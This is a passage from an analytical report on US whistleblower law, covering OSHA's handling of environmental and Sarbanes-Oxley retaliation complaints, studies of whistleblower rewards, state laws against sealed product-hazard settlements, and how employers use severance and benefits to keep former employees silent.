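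Richard Purdy would have been in a much stronger position if 3M had dismissed him over his resignation email. The email was about a chemical that the Toxic Substances Control Act covered, and he sent it to the EPA as well as to his managers, who could hardly have denied knowing about it.

### What the provisions leave out

None of the seven provisions mentions confidentiality agreements. The Labor Department can order an employer to "abate the violation", which might include dropping a retaliatory lawsuit, but the provisions do not state that an employee may break a contract to report a hazard. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the labour board could not stop an employer's lawsuit that had a reasonable basis, even if the employer had brought it to retaliate. The case arose under the law on union organising, one of the models for the environmental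 provisions. A company suing someone who had broken a signed agreement could likewise argue that its lawsuit had a reasonable basis and should be allowed to proceed.

Former employees have some protection, although the statutes say only "employee". OSHA interprets the word to include former employees and job applicants, so a company takes a legal risk if it blacklists someone it has already dismissed. But this interpretation appears in guidance that OSHA can change at any time, and it covers retaliation connected with employment. A comfortably retired engineer has much less to fear from a bad reference than from a lawsuit over an old contract.

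It is unclear whether employees are protected when they report dangers that break no rule. The same guidance first says that employees are protected if they report what they reasonably believe is an environmental hazard, whether or not it turns out to violate the law. It later says that they must reasonably believe someone is breaking an environmental law or regulation. A chemist who is certain that a new compound is dangerous, but knows that no regulation limits it, could meet the first test and fail the second.

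The Toxic Substances Control Act covers some of these cases, because hiding evidence of a substantial risk from the EPA can be a violation even if selling the chemical is legal. The chemist would do better to complain that the company has not reported its results than only that it sells the compound. The law for federal employees addresses the problem more directly by protecting warnings of a substantial and specific danger.

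An employer can also weaken an employee's protection by reassuring them. In one of OSHA's examples, a teacher learns that his school replaced old pipes in one wing because of lead, and he asks the principal about the rest of the building. The principal says that tests showed the other water was safe, but the teacher still tells reporters and parents that it contains lead. His question may be protected, but his later statements are not, because he no longer has a reasonable basis for his belief.

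That seems fair if the tests were sound. It is more troubling when the employer controls all the evidence, as 3M did when its medical director reassured Kris Hansen. A toxicologist who had seen the company's animal studies could reasonably have rejected his assurance, but Hansen had not seen them and would have found it hard to explain why she rejected it.

### What later laws changed

Congress has mostly continued to write separate protections for separate industries. In *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, Shimabukuro and Whitaker (2012) counted at least 18 federal statutes that protect private-sector workers who report wrongdoing. Two later finance laws gave some employees much stronger rights than the environmental laws do.

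Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. It protects employees of companies with publicly traded securities who report securities fraud, certain other kinds of fraud, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. The law covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress, so protection for internal complaints does not depend on an agency's interpretation. It uses the same causation test as the nuclear law. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can go to federal court.

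The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline from 90 to 180 days. It also created a separate claim for double back pay, which an employee can take straight to federal court, usually within six years. The Act introduced rewards for people whose original information leads to large SEC penalties.

These laws can cover a chemical hazard if the company's silence about it is also a fraud. If a listed company tells investors that it faces no serious pollution claims while hiding studies that suggest otherwise, an employee who reports this could have a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. The dismissed chemist would then have until 28 August instead of 31 March to file a complaint. But she would need to have reported that the company misled investors or committed another kind of fraud the law lists, not only that the chemical is toxic.

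The Supreme Court narrowed the Dodd-Frank protection in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC, and he did not file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint in time. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. The SEC had adopted a rule that also protected people who reported only internally, but the justices unanimously held that the law's definition was clear and the rule could not change it.

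The ruling gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before they tell their manager, which is roughly the opposite of what the Third Circuit wanted to encourage in Guttman's case. Courts may also be less willing to look past the words of the Clean Water Act and accept the Labor Department's generous reading, although "proceeding" is vaguer than Dodd-Frank's definition. Barczewski (2024), in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, suggests that Congress may respond to the end of *Chevron* by writing more specific laws. Congress wrote a more specific law for nuclear workers in 1992, when it put internal complaints into the text.

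*Murray v. UBS* (2024) was better for employees. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, wrote reports on mortgage-backed securities and had to certify that they reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant them, and UBS fired him in 2012. A jury found in his favour under Sarbanes-Oxley. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

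The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the decision, but does not have to show that the employer felt any hostility. A manager who sincerely thinks an employee's warnings are disrupting the team can still break the law by dismissing the employee over them. The nuclear law has almost identical wording, so nuclear workers should benefit from the ruling too. The environmental laws use a different test, "motivating factor," so an employer could argue that *Murray* does not apply to them.

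In February 2025, thirteen years after UBS dismissed Murray, the appeals court again threw out the verdict in his case because the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely.

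## What complaint records and studies show about whether protection works

Few employees pursue a case for as long as Trevor Murray did against UBS. Most complaints end with OSHA's investigation, and in about three-quarters of those under the environmental laws, the employee gets nothing from the investigation.

### How environmental complaints end

In the year to September 2023, OSHA opened 41 cases under the six environmental laws, out of 3,243 under all the laws it enforces. It closed 56, including some left over from earlier years. Two ended with a finding that the complaint had merit and 20 with a settlement. OSHA dismissed 26, and the employees withdrew the other eight. OSHA combines the six laws in its figures, so readers can't tell how many cases involved the Toxic Substances Control Act. In May 2026, OSHA's data page still had no figures newer than 2023.

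That year was unusual, because only seven to nine environmental cases had settled in each of the previous five. With numbers this small, a few co-workers settling together could account for much of the increase. Six years of results are more reliable, and they can be compared with results under two laws that give employees much stronger rights.

| How the case ended, 2018–2023 | Environmental laws | Nuclear law | Sarbanes-Oxley |
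|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 11 (4%) | 2 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Settlement | 59 (21%) | 43 (27%) | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissal | 173 (62%) | 91 (57%) | 466 (58%) |
| Withdrawal | 35 (13%) | 17 (11%) | 83 (10%) |
| Employee took the case to federal court | 0 | 6 (4%) | 89 (11%) |
| Total | 278 | 159 | 803 |

The nuclear law has a longer deadline and an easier test than the environmental laws, but its cases ended in a merit finding or settlement only slightly more often, at 28 per cent against 25 per cent. The stronger law may have more effect on whether workers complain at all. It covers a single industry, yet OSHA opened 106 nuclear cases in those six years, nearly half as many as under all six environmental laws. The longer deadline and the notices that nuclear employers must post could both have encouraged complaints, although nuclear workers may also be more used to reporting problems.

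Environmental whistleblower complaints are uncommon. OSHA opened between 42 and 67 cases a year from 2008 to 2018, and only 26 in 2022, according to its *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received*. This could be because employers rarely retaliate, or because employees miss the 30-day deadline or use state law instead.

Employees who settle don't necessarily get much. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the settlements from the 2007 fiscal year for *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009). Five environmental settlements included money, ranging from $2,000 to $99,920. They averaged $41,821, which Jeffrey Wigand had earned in less than two months at Brown & Williamson. Sarbanes-Oxley settlements averaged $133,575.

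Appeals are slow. In 2007 the department's judges closed 15 environmental cases after an average of 363 days, with one taking 945. The Administrative Review Board took between 406 and 1,071 days on each of the nine environmental cases for which GAO could establish the dates. Across all the laws, no more than about a third of appeals ended in the employee's favour.

### Late investigations and fewer staff

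In 2001, the Labor Department's inspector general found that OSHA was missing its deadlines for investigating nuclear and environmental complaints (*Evaluation of OSHA's ERA and EPA Whistleblower Investigations*). Later auditors kept finding missed deadlines.

A 2010 audit of investigations under three other laws also found that about 80 per cent had skipped at least one essential step. The Center for Public Integrity reported that investigators had apparently not tried to interview the employee's witnesses in 37 per cent of cases and had done 46 per cent entirely by phone or email. An employer usually holds the personnel records and can ask managers for statements, so an investigator who does not interview the employee's witnesses may hear mainly the employer's side.

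OSHA then gave the programme its own directorate and budget line and made sure investigators took the required training, according to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2010), which tracks what became of its recommendations. The quality of the work seems to have improved. *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2015), a Department of Labor Office of Inspector General audit of 132 sampled complaints, found that 18 per cent of the reviews had skipped an essential step. However, 72 per cent of investigations were still late.

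The same audit found that OSHA did not reliably or promptly tell other agencies about the violations whistleblowers had alleged, a problem that matters more to the public than to the employee. If a chemist complained that her company had fired her for reporting a toxic leak, OSHA might not tell the EPA about the leak.

The worst results came from OSHA's Region IX, which includes California, where employees had no other office to go to. One of the region's investigators had alleged that the office was failing to protect complainants. For *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020), the inspector general sampled complaints from 2010 to 2018 and found that 96 per cent of the investigations were incomplete and 88 per cent were late, by an average of 634 days. The inspector general found no misconduct and put part of the blame on caseloads about twice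 the national average. Results from one overloaded region can't be taken to represent the whole country.

OSHA had 100 investigators in 2014 and 76 at the end of 2018, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit* reports that by early 2020 the agency took an average of 279 days to close a case, up from 238 in the 2015 audit.

According to the Department of Labor's budget request for 2027, special teams worked through the oldest cases in fiscal 2025, and the average age of an open case fell from 187 days to 151. That is still five times the 30-day limit in the environmental laws, and employees wait longer than the average suggests because those cases were not yet finished. The programme's staff fell from the equivalent of 145 full-time workers in 2023 to 114 in 2026. The department expects to complete 2,574 cases in fiscal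 2026, about a fifth fewer than the year before, and has set a target of 260 days for the average age of open cases.

The administration also wants OSHA to keep only complaints under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. A new Office of Civil Rights would take over complaints under the other 24 laws, including the environmental ones. The department argues that these cases, about 30 per cent of the total, have slowed OSHA's safety work. Richard Miller, a former Democratic congressional adviser, predicted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) that "those other cases are going to rot" in a smaller office.

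The plan would move 38 of the 114 staff, or a third, to handle slightly less than a third of the complaints, so the division itself looks fair. But the new office would also handle discrimination by federal contractors and complaints from the department's own employees. Many whistleblowers make a safety claim and another claim together, and Bloomberg Law quotes an employers' lawyer who worries about overlapping investigations. A chemist who reported fumes both inside and outside a plant could have to deal with two offices.

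### Why so few employees win

A low success rate could mean that the law is weak, that OSHA applies it badly, or that most complaints are weak. It could also mean that employers settle the strong cases before a ruling.

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) provides the best evidence that the law and its application are to blame. Moberly read more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley, which many scholars considered one of the strongest whistleblower laws in the world. Employees won 3.6 per cent of the decisions at the investigation stage and 6.5 per cent of those before a judge. Moberly found that officials had read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. Many employees lost on preliminary questions, such as whether they had complained in time or worked for a company the law covered, so nobody ruled on why they had been dismissed.

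In 2010, Congress doubled the time employees have to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, but findings in their favour have not become more common. From 2018 to 2023, OSHA found merit in nine complaints and dismissed 466, so employees won about 2 per cent of these decisions. Either the deadline was not the main obstacle, or the extra time led employees to file more weak claims.

Settlements can greatly distort these figures. Suppose 100 employees complain and 40 have strong cases. If employers settle 30 of the strong cases, OSHA is left with ten strong cases and 60 weak ones. Even if it decided every one correctly, employees would win only 14 per cent of the decided cases. In 2007, OSHA tried to settle every complaint it thought had merit, and about 95 per cent of those settled, according to GAO. Of the remaining 19, seven ended with an order to the employer. OSHA sent the other twelve to the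 department's lawyers, who took none of them to court.

So merit findings alone are a poor measure of success, and counting settlements too makes more sense. But when GAO checked the files, it found that OSHA had recorded some dismissed and withdrawn complaints as settled. Correcting this lowered the overall success rate for 2007 from 21 to 19 per cent. A settlement also does not prove retaliation, since an employer may pay a small sum to avoid a larger legal bill.

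Some complaints never enter the figures. In 2007, investigators could turn away complaints under three laws, including the main workplace safety law, without recording them centrally. One regional office turned away 222 and investigated 163, while another turned away two and investigated 73. Environmental complaints were supposed to get a written decision unless the employee withdrew, so comparing their success rates with those under the three laws can be misleading. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints under all the laws it enforces and opened 3,352 cases.

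The outcome of an employee's case is also only part of what a law achieves. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) found that companies whose employees had filed Sarbanes-Oxley complaints became less likely to misreport their accounts afterwards, compared with similar companies. A complaint may therefore change a company's behaviour even if the person who made it loses. The law works best when an employee reports a hazard and keeps their job without ever needing OSHA, but OSHA's records don't include these cases.

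### Whether less risk brings more reports

In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees made more safety complaints to OSHA when their state made unemployment benefits more generous, because they lost less money if they were fired. Each state sets its own benefits, so the risk of speaking up changed for some employees and not others. This allowed the researchers to test whether protection encourages people to speak.

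This is among the most relevant evidence for chemical workers because it concerns physical hazards and money. Employees can't choose when their state raises benefits, so the result is unlikely to reflect only braver people taking safer jobs, although other conditions may also be changing when states raise benefits. The result also fits Wigand, who kept quiet about his employer until his family's medical cover ended. But a missing guardrail is easy to see and report. Unemployment benefits would have replaced only a small part of Wigand's salary and would not have protected him from a lawsuit over his confidentiality agreement.

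Legal protection also seems to help. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval studied what happened as state courts began to limit at-will dismissal, and concluded that workplaces became safer. The study measures safety itself, which complaint figures can't do.

Complaints can even fall while workplaces become more dangerous. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, by Grittner and Johnson, examined a programme that made deportation more likely in some US counties. Workplaces with Hispanic employees then had fewer safety complaints but more injuries. Grittner and Johnson think employers took less care once their workers were afraid to complain. Similarly, the fall in environmental cases to 26 in 2022 doesn't show an improvement without separate evidence about pollution or retaliation.

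In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Their sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed. A later paper by the same authors, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimates that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. It bases this on what turned up after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. Nobody has a comparable estimate for chemical hazards, since a change of auditor doesn't bring in new outside experts to review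 a company's toxicity studies.

### Whether cash rewards help

An employee who sues under the False Claims Act usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million. The environmental laws offer almost nothing similar, though the Clean Air Act lets the EPA pay up to $10,000 for information that leads to a conviction or penalty.

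The argument for larger rewards is that back pay arrives years late and can't restore a career in an industry where nobody will hire you. A reward can make up for that loss, and it gives lawyers a reason to take the case. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the False Claims Act therefore often applies, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large.

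Two studies also suggest that rewards deter fraud. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis studied whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare, the US health programme for older people, and estimated that deterrence saved about ten times the amount of the settlements. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to rewards with companies already covered by similar state laws. They estimated that the SEC's programme made accounting fraud 12 to 22 per cent less likely.

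Opponents of paying whistleblowers worry that the money attracts unhelpful reports. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Opponents also worry that an employee might let a problem grow to increase the penalty and so the award, or might not tell a manager who could have fixed it. The SEC can cut an award for unreasonable delay, but only if it learns of the delay. Britain's financial regulators reviewed the American system in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) and found no evidence that it produced more or better disclosures, but most of the stronger research came later.

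Taking or seeking money can also damage a witness's credibility. Brown & Williamson could point to the $12,000 that CBS had paid Wigand, and to the settlement that Merrell Williams had tried to negotiate before his papers became public. This is a greater risk for a scientist whose evidence depends on judgement than for an accountant who has a forged invoice as proof.

A more subtle objection is that payment may weaken the sense of duty that makes people speak. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) put hypothetical cases to more than 2,000 people and concluded that a reward would sometimes reduce reporting. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) used a laboratory experiment with real money and found that rewards made people substantially more likely to report, with little sign of displacing other motives. The two results conflict less than they seem to,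 because Feldman and Lobel's concern applies most to small rewards, such as $10,000 for risking a career.

On balance, the evidence favours large rewards for exposing financial fraud, but there is much less evidence on rewards for exposing dangerous products. The best-known example is Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who reported that the company was mishandling recalls of cars with faulty engines. Hyundai fired him, and in 2021 the US road safety regulator paid him more than $24 million. He could collect the reward because carmakers must report safety defects, and Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had paid large penalties over their defects.

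Penalties against chemical companies have often been far smaller. 3M paid $1.5 million for its reporting failures. On the SEC's scale, an insider who had exposed them would have received between $150,000 and $450,000, or roughly six to eighteen months of Wigand's old salary. Where a product is dangerous but legal, as cigarettes were, there may be no penalty to share. A reward also would not have led Kris Hansen to come forward in 1999, because she did not know then that she had a hazard to report.

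## Laws against secret settlements over dangerous products

Sometimes a lawsuit forces a company to hand over evidence of a danger, and a court order or settlement then keeps that evidence secret. Starting in 1990, several states passed sunshine-in-litigation laws to prevent this by limiting secret settlements and sealed court records where a hazard threatens the public.

### How evidence from one lawsuit stays hidden from the next victim

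In 1988, thirteen-year-old Brock Aleksich was holding a Remington Model 700 rifle in Butte, Montana, when it fired and hit his brother in both legs. The family sued in January 1991. The federal court's file contained evidence that Remington had known about the defect for decades, but the court sealed the file and listed the case as "Sealed v. Sealed". On 23 October 2000, 85 miles from Butte, Barb Barber lifted the safety catch on her own Model 700 to unload it. The gun fired and killed her nine-year-old son, Gus. She said her finger was nowhere near the trigger.

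Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026) tell this story in *[Sealed Document]*, a study of secrecy in the federal courts. Gus's father persuaded the Montana court to unseal part of the file in 2012. Two years later, a Missouri judge refused to seal documents showing that Remington had known about the trigger since the late 1940s, and the company recalled the rifles. By then, nearly 200 people had died in shootings blamed on the defect, according to *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion* (2019), by two Reuters journalists. Gus's father believes that his son might be alive if the courts had not kept the evidence secret. Nobody can prove that. Few hunters read court files, but reporters and lawyers for other victims do, and they could have warned people.

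Evidence can disappear at four points in a lawsuit:

1. During discovery, the judge signs a protective order that stops the victim's lawyers from sharing the company's documents. Judges grant 95 to 97 per cent of the orders that both sides have agreed on, according to Stanford Law School's *Transparency in Litigation*.
2. One side files some of the documents to support an argument. They are now court records, which the public can normally read, so the company asks the judge to seal them.
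3. The company settles and pays the victim partly for a promise of silence. The agreement usually stays out of the court file.
4. The victim's lawyers return or destroy the company's documents. Some courts also give sealed filings back to the parties after the case ends.

After a secret settlement, the next victim's lawyer has to start again, perhaps without knowing what to ask for. This was less of a problem when federal rules required lawyers to file their discovery in court. In 1978, Ron Motley, a lawyer for sick asbestos workers, found a list of evidence in a public court file in Newark. It led him to the papers of a manufacturer's president, who had written in 1935 that "the less said about asbestos", the better. Since 2000, the rules have generally barred lawyers from filing discovery material, according to *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), a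 Reuters investigation reprinted by Claims Journal.

### What triggers each law

| Law | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act (1990) | Something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury" | Bars court orders that conceal the hazard, and voids contract terms that do |
| Texas Rule 76a (1990) | A request to seal court records, including some discovery that nobody has filed | Requires a serious interest in secrecy that clearly outweighs openness and any danger to the public |
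| Washington's public hazard law (1993, replaced in 1994) | A claim over a product or toxic substance that may injure other people in a similar way | Allows secrecy only if a court finds it is in the public interest |
| South Carolina federal court rule (2002) | A settlement agreement filed with the court | Bars sealing the agreement under the rule |
| Federal bills (since the early 1990s, none passed) | A secrecy order in a case that affects public health or safety | Would have limited the order |

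The definition in the Florida House of Representatives' *Sunshine in Litigation Act* covers devices, products, procedures and people. After the shooting in Butte, the Model 700 would have met both parts of the definition, because the rifle had injured someone and other owners were still using the same model. If the case had been in a Florida state court after the Act took effect, a judge who accepted the family's account could not have hidden the evidence about the trigger.

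The definition does not cover a product that is likely to cause injury but has not yet done so. If a company's tests show that a new solvent causes tumours in rats, for example, the solvent falls outside the definition as long as no worker has fallen ill. This is a serious weakness, because company scientists are often in the best position to warn people before anyone gets hurt. Financial losses do not count either. In 2000, a Florida appeals court held, in an opinion by Judge Gross, that a lending practice that only cost people money was not a public hazard.

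Texas's rule does not require that anyone has already been injured. It treats unfiled discovery as a court record if it concerns matters with a "probable adverse effect" on public health or safety, as the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1997) quotes it. It treats unfiled settlement agreements about such dangers the same way, except for the sum paid. The solvent tests could therefore qualify, but only if somebody sued and obtained them.

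Washington's law applies to terms "settling, concluding, or terminating" a claim, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Product liability/hazardous substance claims*. The hazard and the risk to others need only be "alleged", so a victim does not have to prove the danger first. But the judge must weigh the public's right to know about the danger against the case for secrecy.

South Carolina's rule is the narrowest. Joseph Anderson, then the district's chief judge, proposed it after learning that courts had sealed evidence of a defect in Firestone tyres before more people died. He thought that "arguably some lives were lost" as a result, according to the Virginia Coalition for Open Government's *Momentum building to prohibit secret settlement orders*. But the rule covers only agreements filed with the court, and most companies can keep theirs out of the file. The lawyers Poliakoff,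 Hines and Richardson pointed out in *Secret settlements* (2004) that South Carolina had restricted secret settlements, not prohibited them.

In Congress, Senator Herb Kohl's bill to limit protective orders failed by two votes in the 1990s. Business groups said it would make lawsuits slower and more expensive, and the judge who chaired the federal rules committee warned that it would multiply disputes over discovery. Later versions also failed. In 2020, the law professor Eugene Volokh and two campaign groups asked the committee for a national rule that would generally unseal records 60 days after a case ended. Engstrom and colleagues report in their 2026 draft that the committee still seems inclined to leave the rules unchanged.

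### How much the courts hide

Secrecy looks rare when measured by sealed settlements. *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues, 2004), a study by the federal courts' research agency, the Federal Judicial Center, examined 288,846 civil cases that had ended in 2001 or 2002. Only 1,270 of them, or 0.44 per cent, had sealed settlement agreements. The original complaint was open in 97 per cent of those 1,270 cases, and the seal on the agreement usually hid only the amount paid.

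Only 258 of the 1,270 sealed settlements were in product liability cases, and more than half of those cases came from a single plane crash. The study found eight sealed settlements among 8,126 cases in South Carolina, and almost all of those cases must have ended before Anderson's rule took effect in November 2002. The rule therefore banned a practice that was already rare in his court, occurring in about one in a thousand cases.

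The study could not count private settlements that nobody filed in court, which Reagan and colleagues acknowledge are common. They also excluded cases where the only sealed papers were attached to earlier motions. A company's internal documents are most likely to be in those attachments, so the 0.44 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often courts hide evidence of a danger.

Reuters reporters read the court dockets of 115 of the largest groups of product liability cases from the previous 20 years, which covered nearly 250,000 individual claims. They found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of the 115, and had given no explanation in 85 per cent of those. The reporters had to infer what the sealed papers contained from unredacted passages and other public filings. These huge cases also may not be typical. Levine and Girion also say that hundreds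 of thousands of people were killed or seriously injured after judges sealed evidence in a handful of cases, including those over opioids. That figure does not show how many of them would have escaped harm if the evidence had been public.

*[Sealed Document]* also covers ordinary cases, using records from more than two million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2011. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that judges granted at least 90 per cent of requests to seal. A high rate could mean that lawyers ask only with good reason, so the researchers also read more than 600 of the orders. Half did not mention the legal test for sealing, and most of the others applied the wrong test, typically the easier-to-meet "good cause" test for protective orders.

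The other side neither opposed nor expressly supported about three-quarters of the requests to seal. A victim's lawyer who opposes a seal to protect strangers may delay the client's payment. The judge has a crowded docket, and no one in the courtroom represents people who might later buy the rifle.

Local court rules don't help much. Only eleven federal districts, or 12 per cent, have a specific standard for sealing in civil cases that includes what their appeals court requires, according to findings by the law professor David Ardia published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

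### How often courts use these laws

Florida's Act produced few court rulings in its early years. Shaw, a Florida lawyer, found this surprising in *Sunshine in litigation* and suggested that either few people knew about the Act or its meaning was too clear to argue over. Another explanation is that both sides usually want the case to end, so once a victim has accepted a settlement, neither has much reason to tell the judge that its terms are illegal. The Florida Senate's *Review of the Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2011) noted that scholars had questioned how well the Act worked and how clear its guidelines were.

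Companies have complained about the cases in which lawyers did use the Act. The law firm Carlton Fields describes one in which a court labeled a Ford product a "public hazard" and opposing lawyers, some of whom had other cases against the company, quickly circulated the order. The firm argues that courts need to hold a hearing before making such a finding. That seems fair, since the finding can hurt a company well before any trial, but a hearing also makes the Act slower and more expensive to use.

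In *Martin v. American Honda Motor Company Inc.*, Honda asked a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina to remove a settlement amount from a court transcript. The judge refused, partly because of the 2002 rule. The rule worked, but it revealed the settlement amount rather than a danger.

### The objections

Businesses predicted that openness would discourage settlements. When South Carolina proposed its rule, lawyers warned in Business Insurance's *Court seeks to ban sealed settlements* (2002) that it could hamper discovery, encourage more lawsuits and set minimum prices for future claims. The best evidence on this comes from harassment and discrimination cases. California's STAND Act of 2018 stopped parties from using settlements to hide the facts of sexual harassment, assault and sex discrimination claims, and a later law extended this to other kinds of discrimination.

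*Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 250,000 Los Angeles court filings from before and after the change. New cases fell modestly and slightly more cases lasted over 18 months, but people kept settling. Of nearly two dozen lawyers the researchers interviewed, only one thought the law had weakened victims' bargaining power, and only in about a tenth of cases. The researchers did not have the settlement amounts, so their evidence that payments did not fall is weaker.

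The Act lets the parties keep the sum secret, which the researchers think helps explain why so little changed. A similar exception could work for dangerous products. But a manufacturer that has sold a million defective rifles has more to lose from publishing the facts than an employer with one harassment claim, because every other owner might sue. A collapse in settlements seems unlikely given the California result, but the effect could still be larger in product cases.

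Trade secrets are a more legitimate concern. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement by Justice Gonzalez and Justice Hecht* (1990) called Rule 76a "excessive". The two Texas judges thought it reasonable to make public the papers a company had chosen to file, but much less reasonable to make public information it had been forced to hand over.

Thirty years later, Hecht was chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court when it heard a case involving HouseCanary. A jury had found that a customer wrongly took the company's trade secrets. The majority held that the state's trade secrets act did not let HouseCanary bypass Rule 76a altogether. In a separate opinion, Hecht objected that the company now had to "fight the whole world" to protect what it already owned.

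HouseCanary's case involved no danger to the public, which makes Hecht's complaint more persuasive. A judge can often black out a formula and still release a test result showing that it is poisonous. Companies also tend to ask for more secrecy than they need. In one federal case, the parties sealed 8,000 pages but tried to protect only one after an appeals court questioned the sealing.

In 2022, the Texas court's advisory committee considered a draft that would instead have presumed that records should be sealed if a protective order covered them or the parties had agreed to keep them secret. A law professor at Texas Tech University (2022) urged the committee to reject the draft because it conflicted with the federal presumption of openness.

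Privacy is easier to protect, since California lets victims keep their names secret and courts routinely seal medical records. *Doe v. Haley et al*, a U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina case about a traumatised child, notes that judges can shield a vulnerable person even under South Carolina's strict wording. The Aleksich brothers' medical details could have stayed private without hiding what Remington knew about its trigger.

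Companies also worry about publicity for unproven claims. A Ford lawyer told Congress in 1994 that these cause "substantial harm" and mislead the public. Yet Reagan and colleagues found that the complaint, which contains the allegations, is nearly always open anyway. Sealing the evidence leaves the public with the allegations but without the documents that might confirm or disprove them. Opening the file can still be unfair if one side has filed only the most damaging documents, but the company can respond by filing others.

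### What an insider gains

These laws can indirectly help whistleblowers like Jeffrey Wigand. If court files are open, an employee can point reporters to evidence that is already public instead of copying internal records. But a victim first has to sue and obtain the right documents.

Most of these laws do not apply to an employee's own contract. Wigand's agreement settled a suit over breach of contract, not an injury, so Washington's law would not have covered it. The Texas and South Carolina laws apply to what happens in court, not to what an employee signed at work. Florida's Act is a possible exception because it refers to any "agreement or contract" that conceals a public hazard, which could include an employee's NDA. Even in Florida, an employee would probably have to speak before learning whether a judge agreed that the product was a hazard. The Act also does not stop an employer from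 dismissing the employee.

People who see sealed evidence through a lawsuit also risk penalties if they disclose it. David Egilman, a doctor and expert witness in a case over the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, gave company records to The New York Times. The manufacturer, Eli Lilly, threatened to seek criminal sanctions, and in 2007 Egilman agreed to pay the company $100,000. About a year later, Lilly pleaded guilty to illegally marketing the drug and agreed to pay $1.4 billion. When Egilman later saw records about the opioid OxyContin, he asked a Massachusetts judge to unseal them instead of giving them to the press. The judge seemed sceptical, and Egilman dropped the case for fear of setting a bad precedent.

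Private arbitration can keep a dispute out of court. The parties agree in a contract that an arbitrator will decide any dispute between them, usually in closed hearings. Unless someone later goes to court over the result, there is no court file for a Texas or South Carolina judge to open. Gus Barber's family had not signed such a contract with Remington, but an employee may have signed one on the first day of work.

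If the employer then accused the employee of breaking an NDA, the employee could still argue that Florida law voided the agreement, but would have to persuade the arbitrator in private. Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026) reports that people who have settled harassment claims also worry about private arbitration. One person called the STAND Act a "tremendous relief" because victims no longer had to fear that their abusers would sue them or bring them into "a secret arbitration".

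## Severance, health benefits and company shares as means of buying silence

In 1993 Brown & Williamson stopped Jeffrey Wigand's severance pay and his family's medical cover before any court had decided whether he had broken his contract. A company that has only a confidentiality agreement must sue and prove both a breach and its loss. If the company also controls something the former employee needs, it can withhold it, and the former employee has to find a lawyer and sue. Companies rarely have to do this, because most people keep quiet when they know what they could lose.

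### Three kinds of leverage

| | Severance pay in instalments | Health cover | Vested equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | New money in return for promises | Insurance for a fixed period | Shares or share rights the employee has already earned |
| Who needs it most | Someone without another job | Someone with an illness in the family | Someone whose savings are mostly in the company |
| What the company can do | Stop paying | Stop the cover | Cancel the shares or block their sale |
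| When the threat ends | With the last payment | When the cover runs out | When the person can sell, perhaps years later |

Severance paid monthly gives an executive less reason to stay silent as the payments run out. An executive owed two years' pay at Wigand's old salary would have $600,000 to lose on the first day, but only $100,000 after 20 months. If the company paid the full amount at once, it would have to sue to get any of it back.

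Health cover is harder to put a price on, because its value depends on the health of the people it covers. The threat of losing it is probably weaker in the United States than it was in 1993. Since 2014, insurers have not been able to refuse people because of an existing illness, though someone who loses an employer's plan may still face high premiums.

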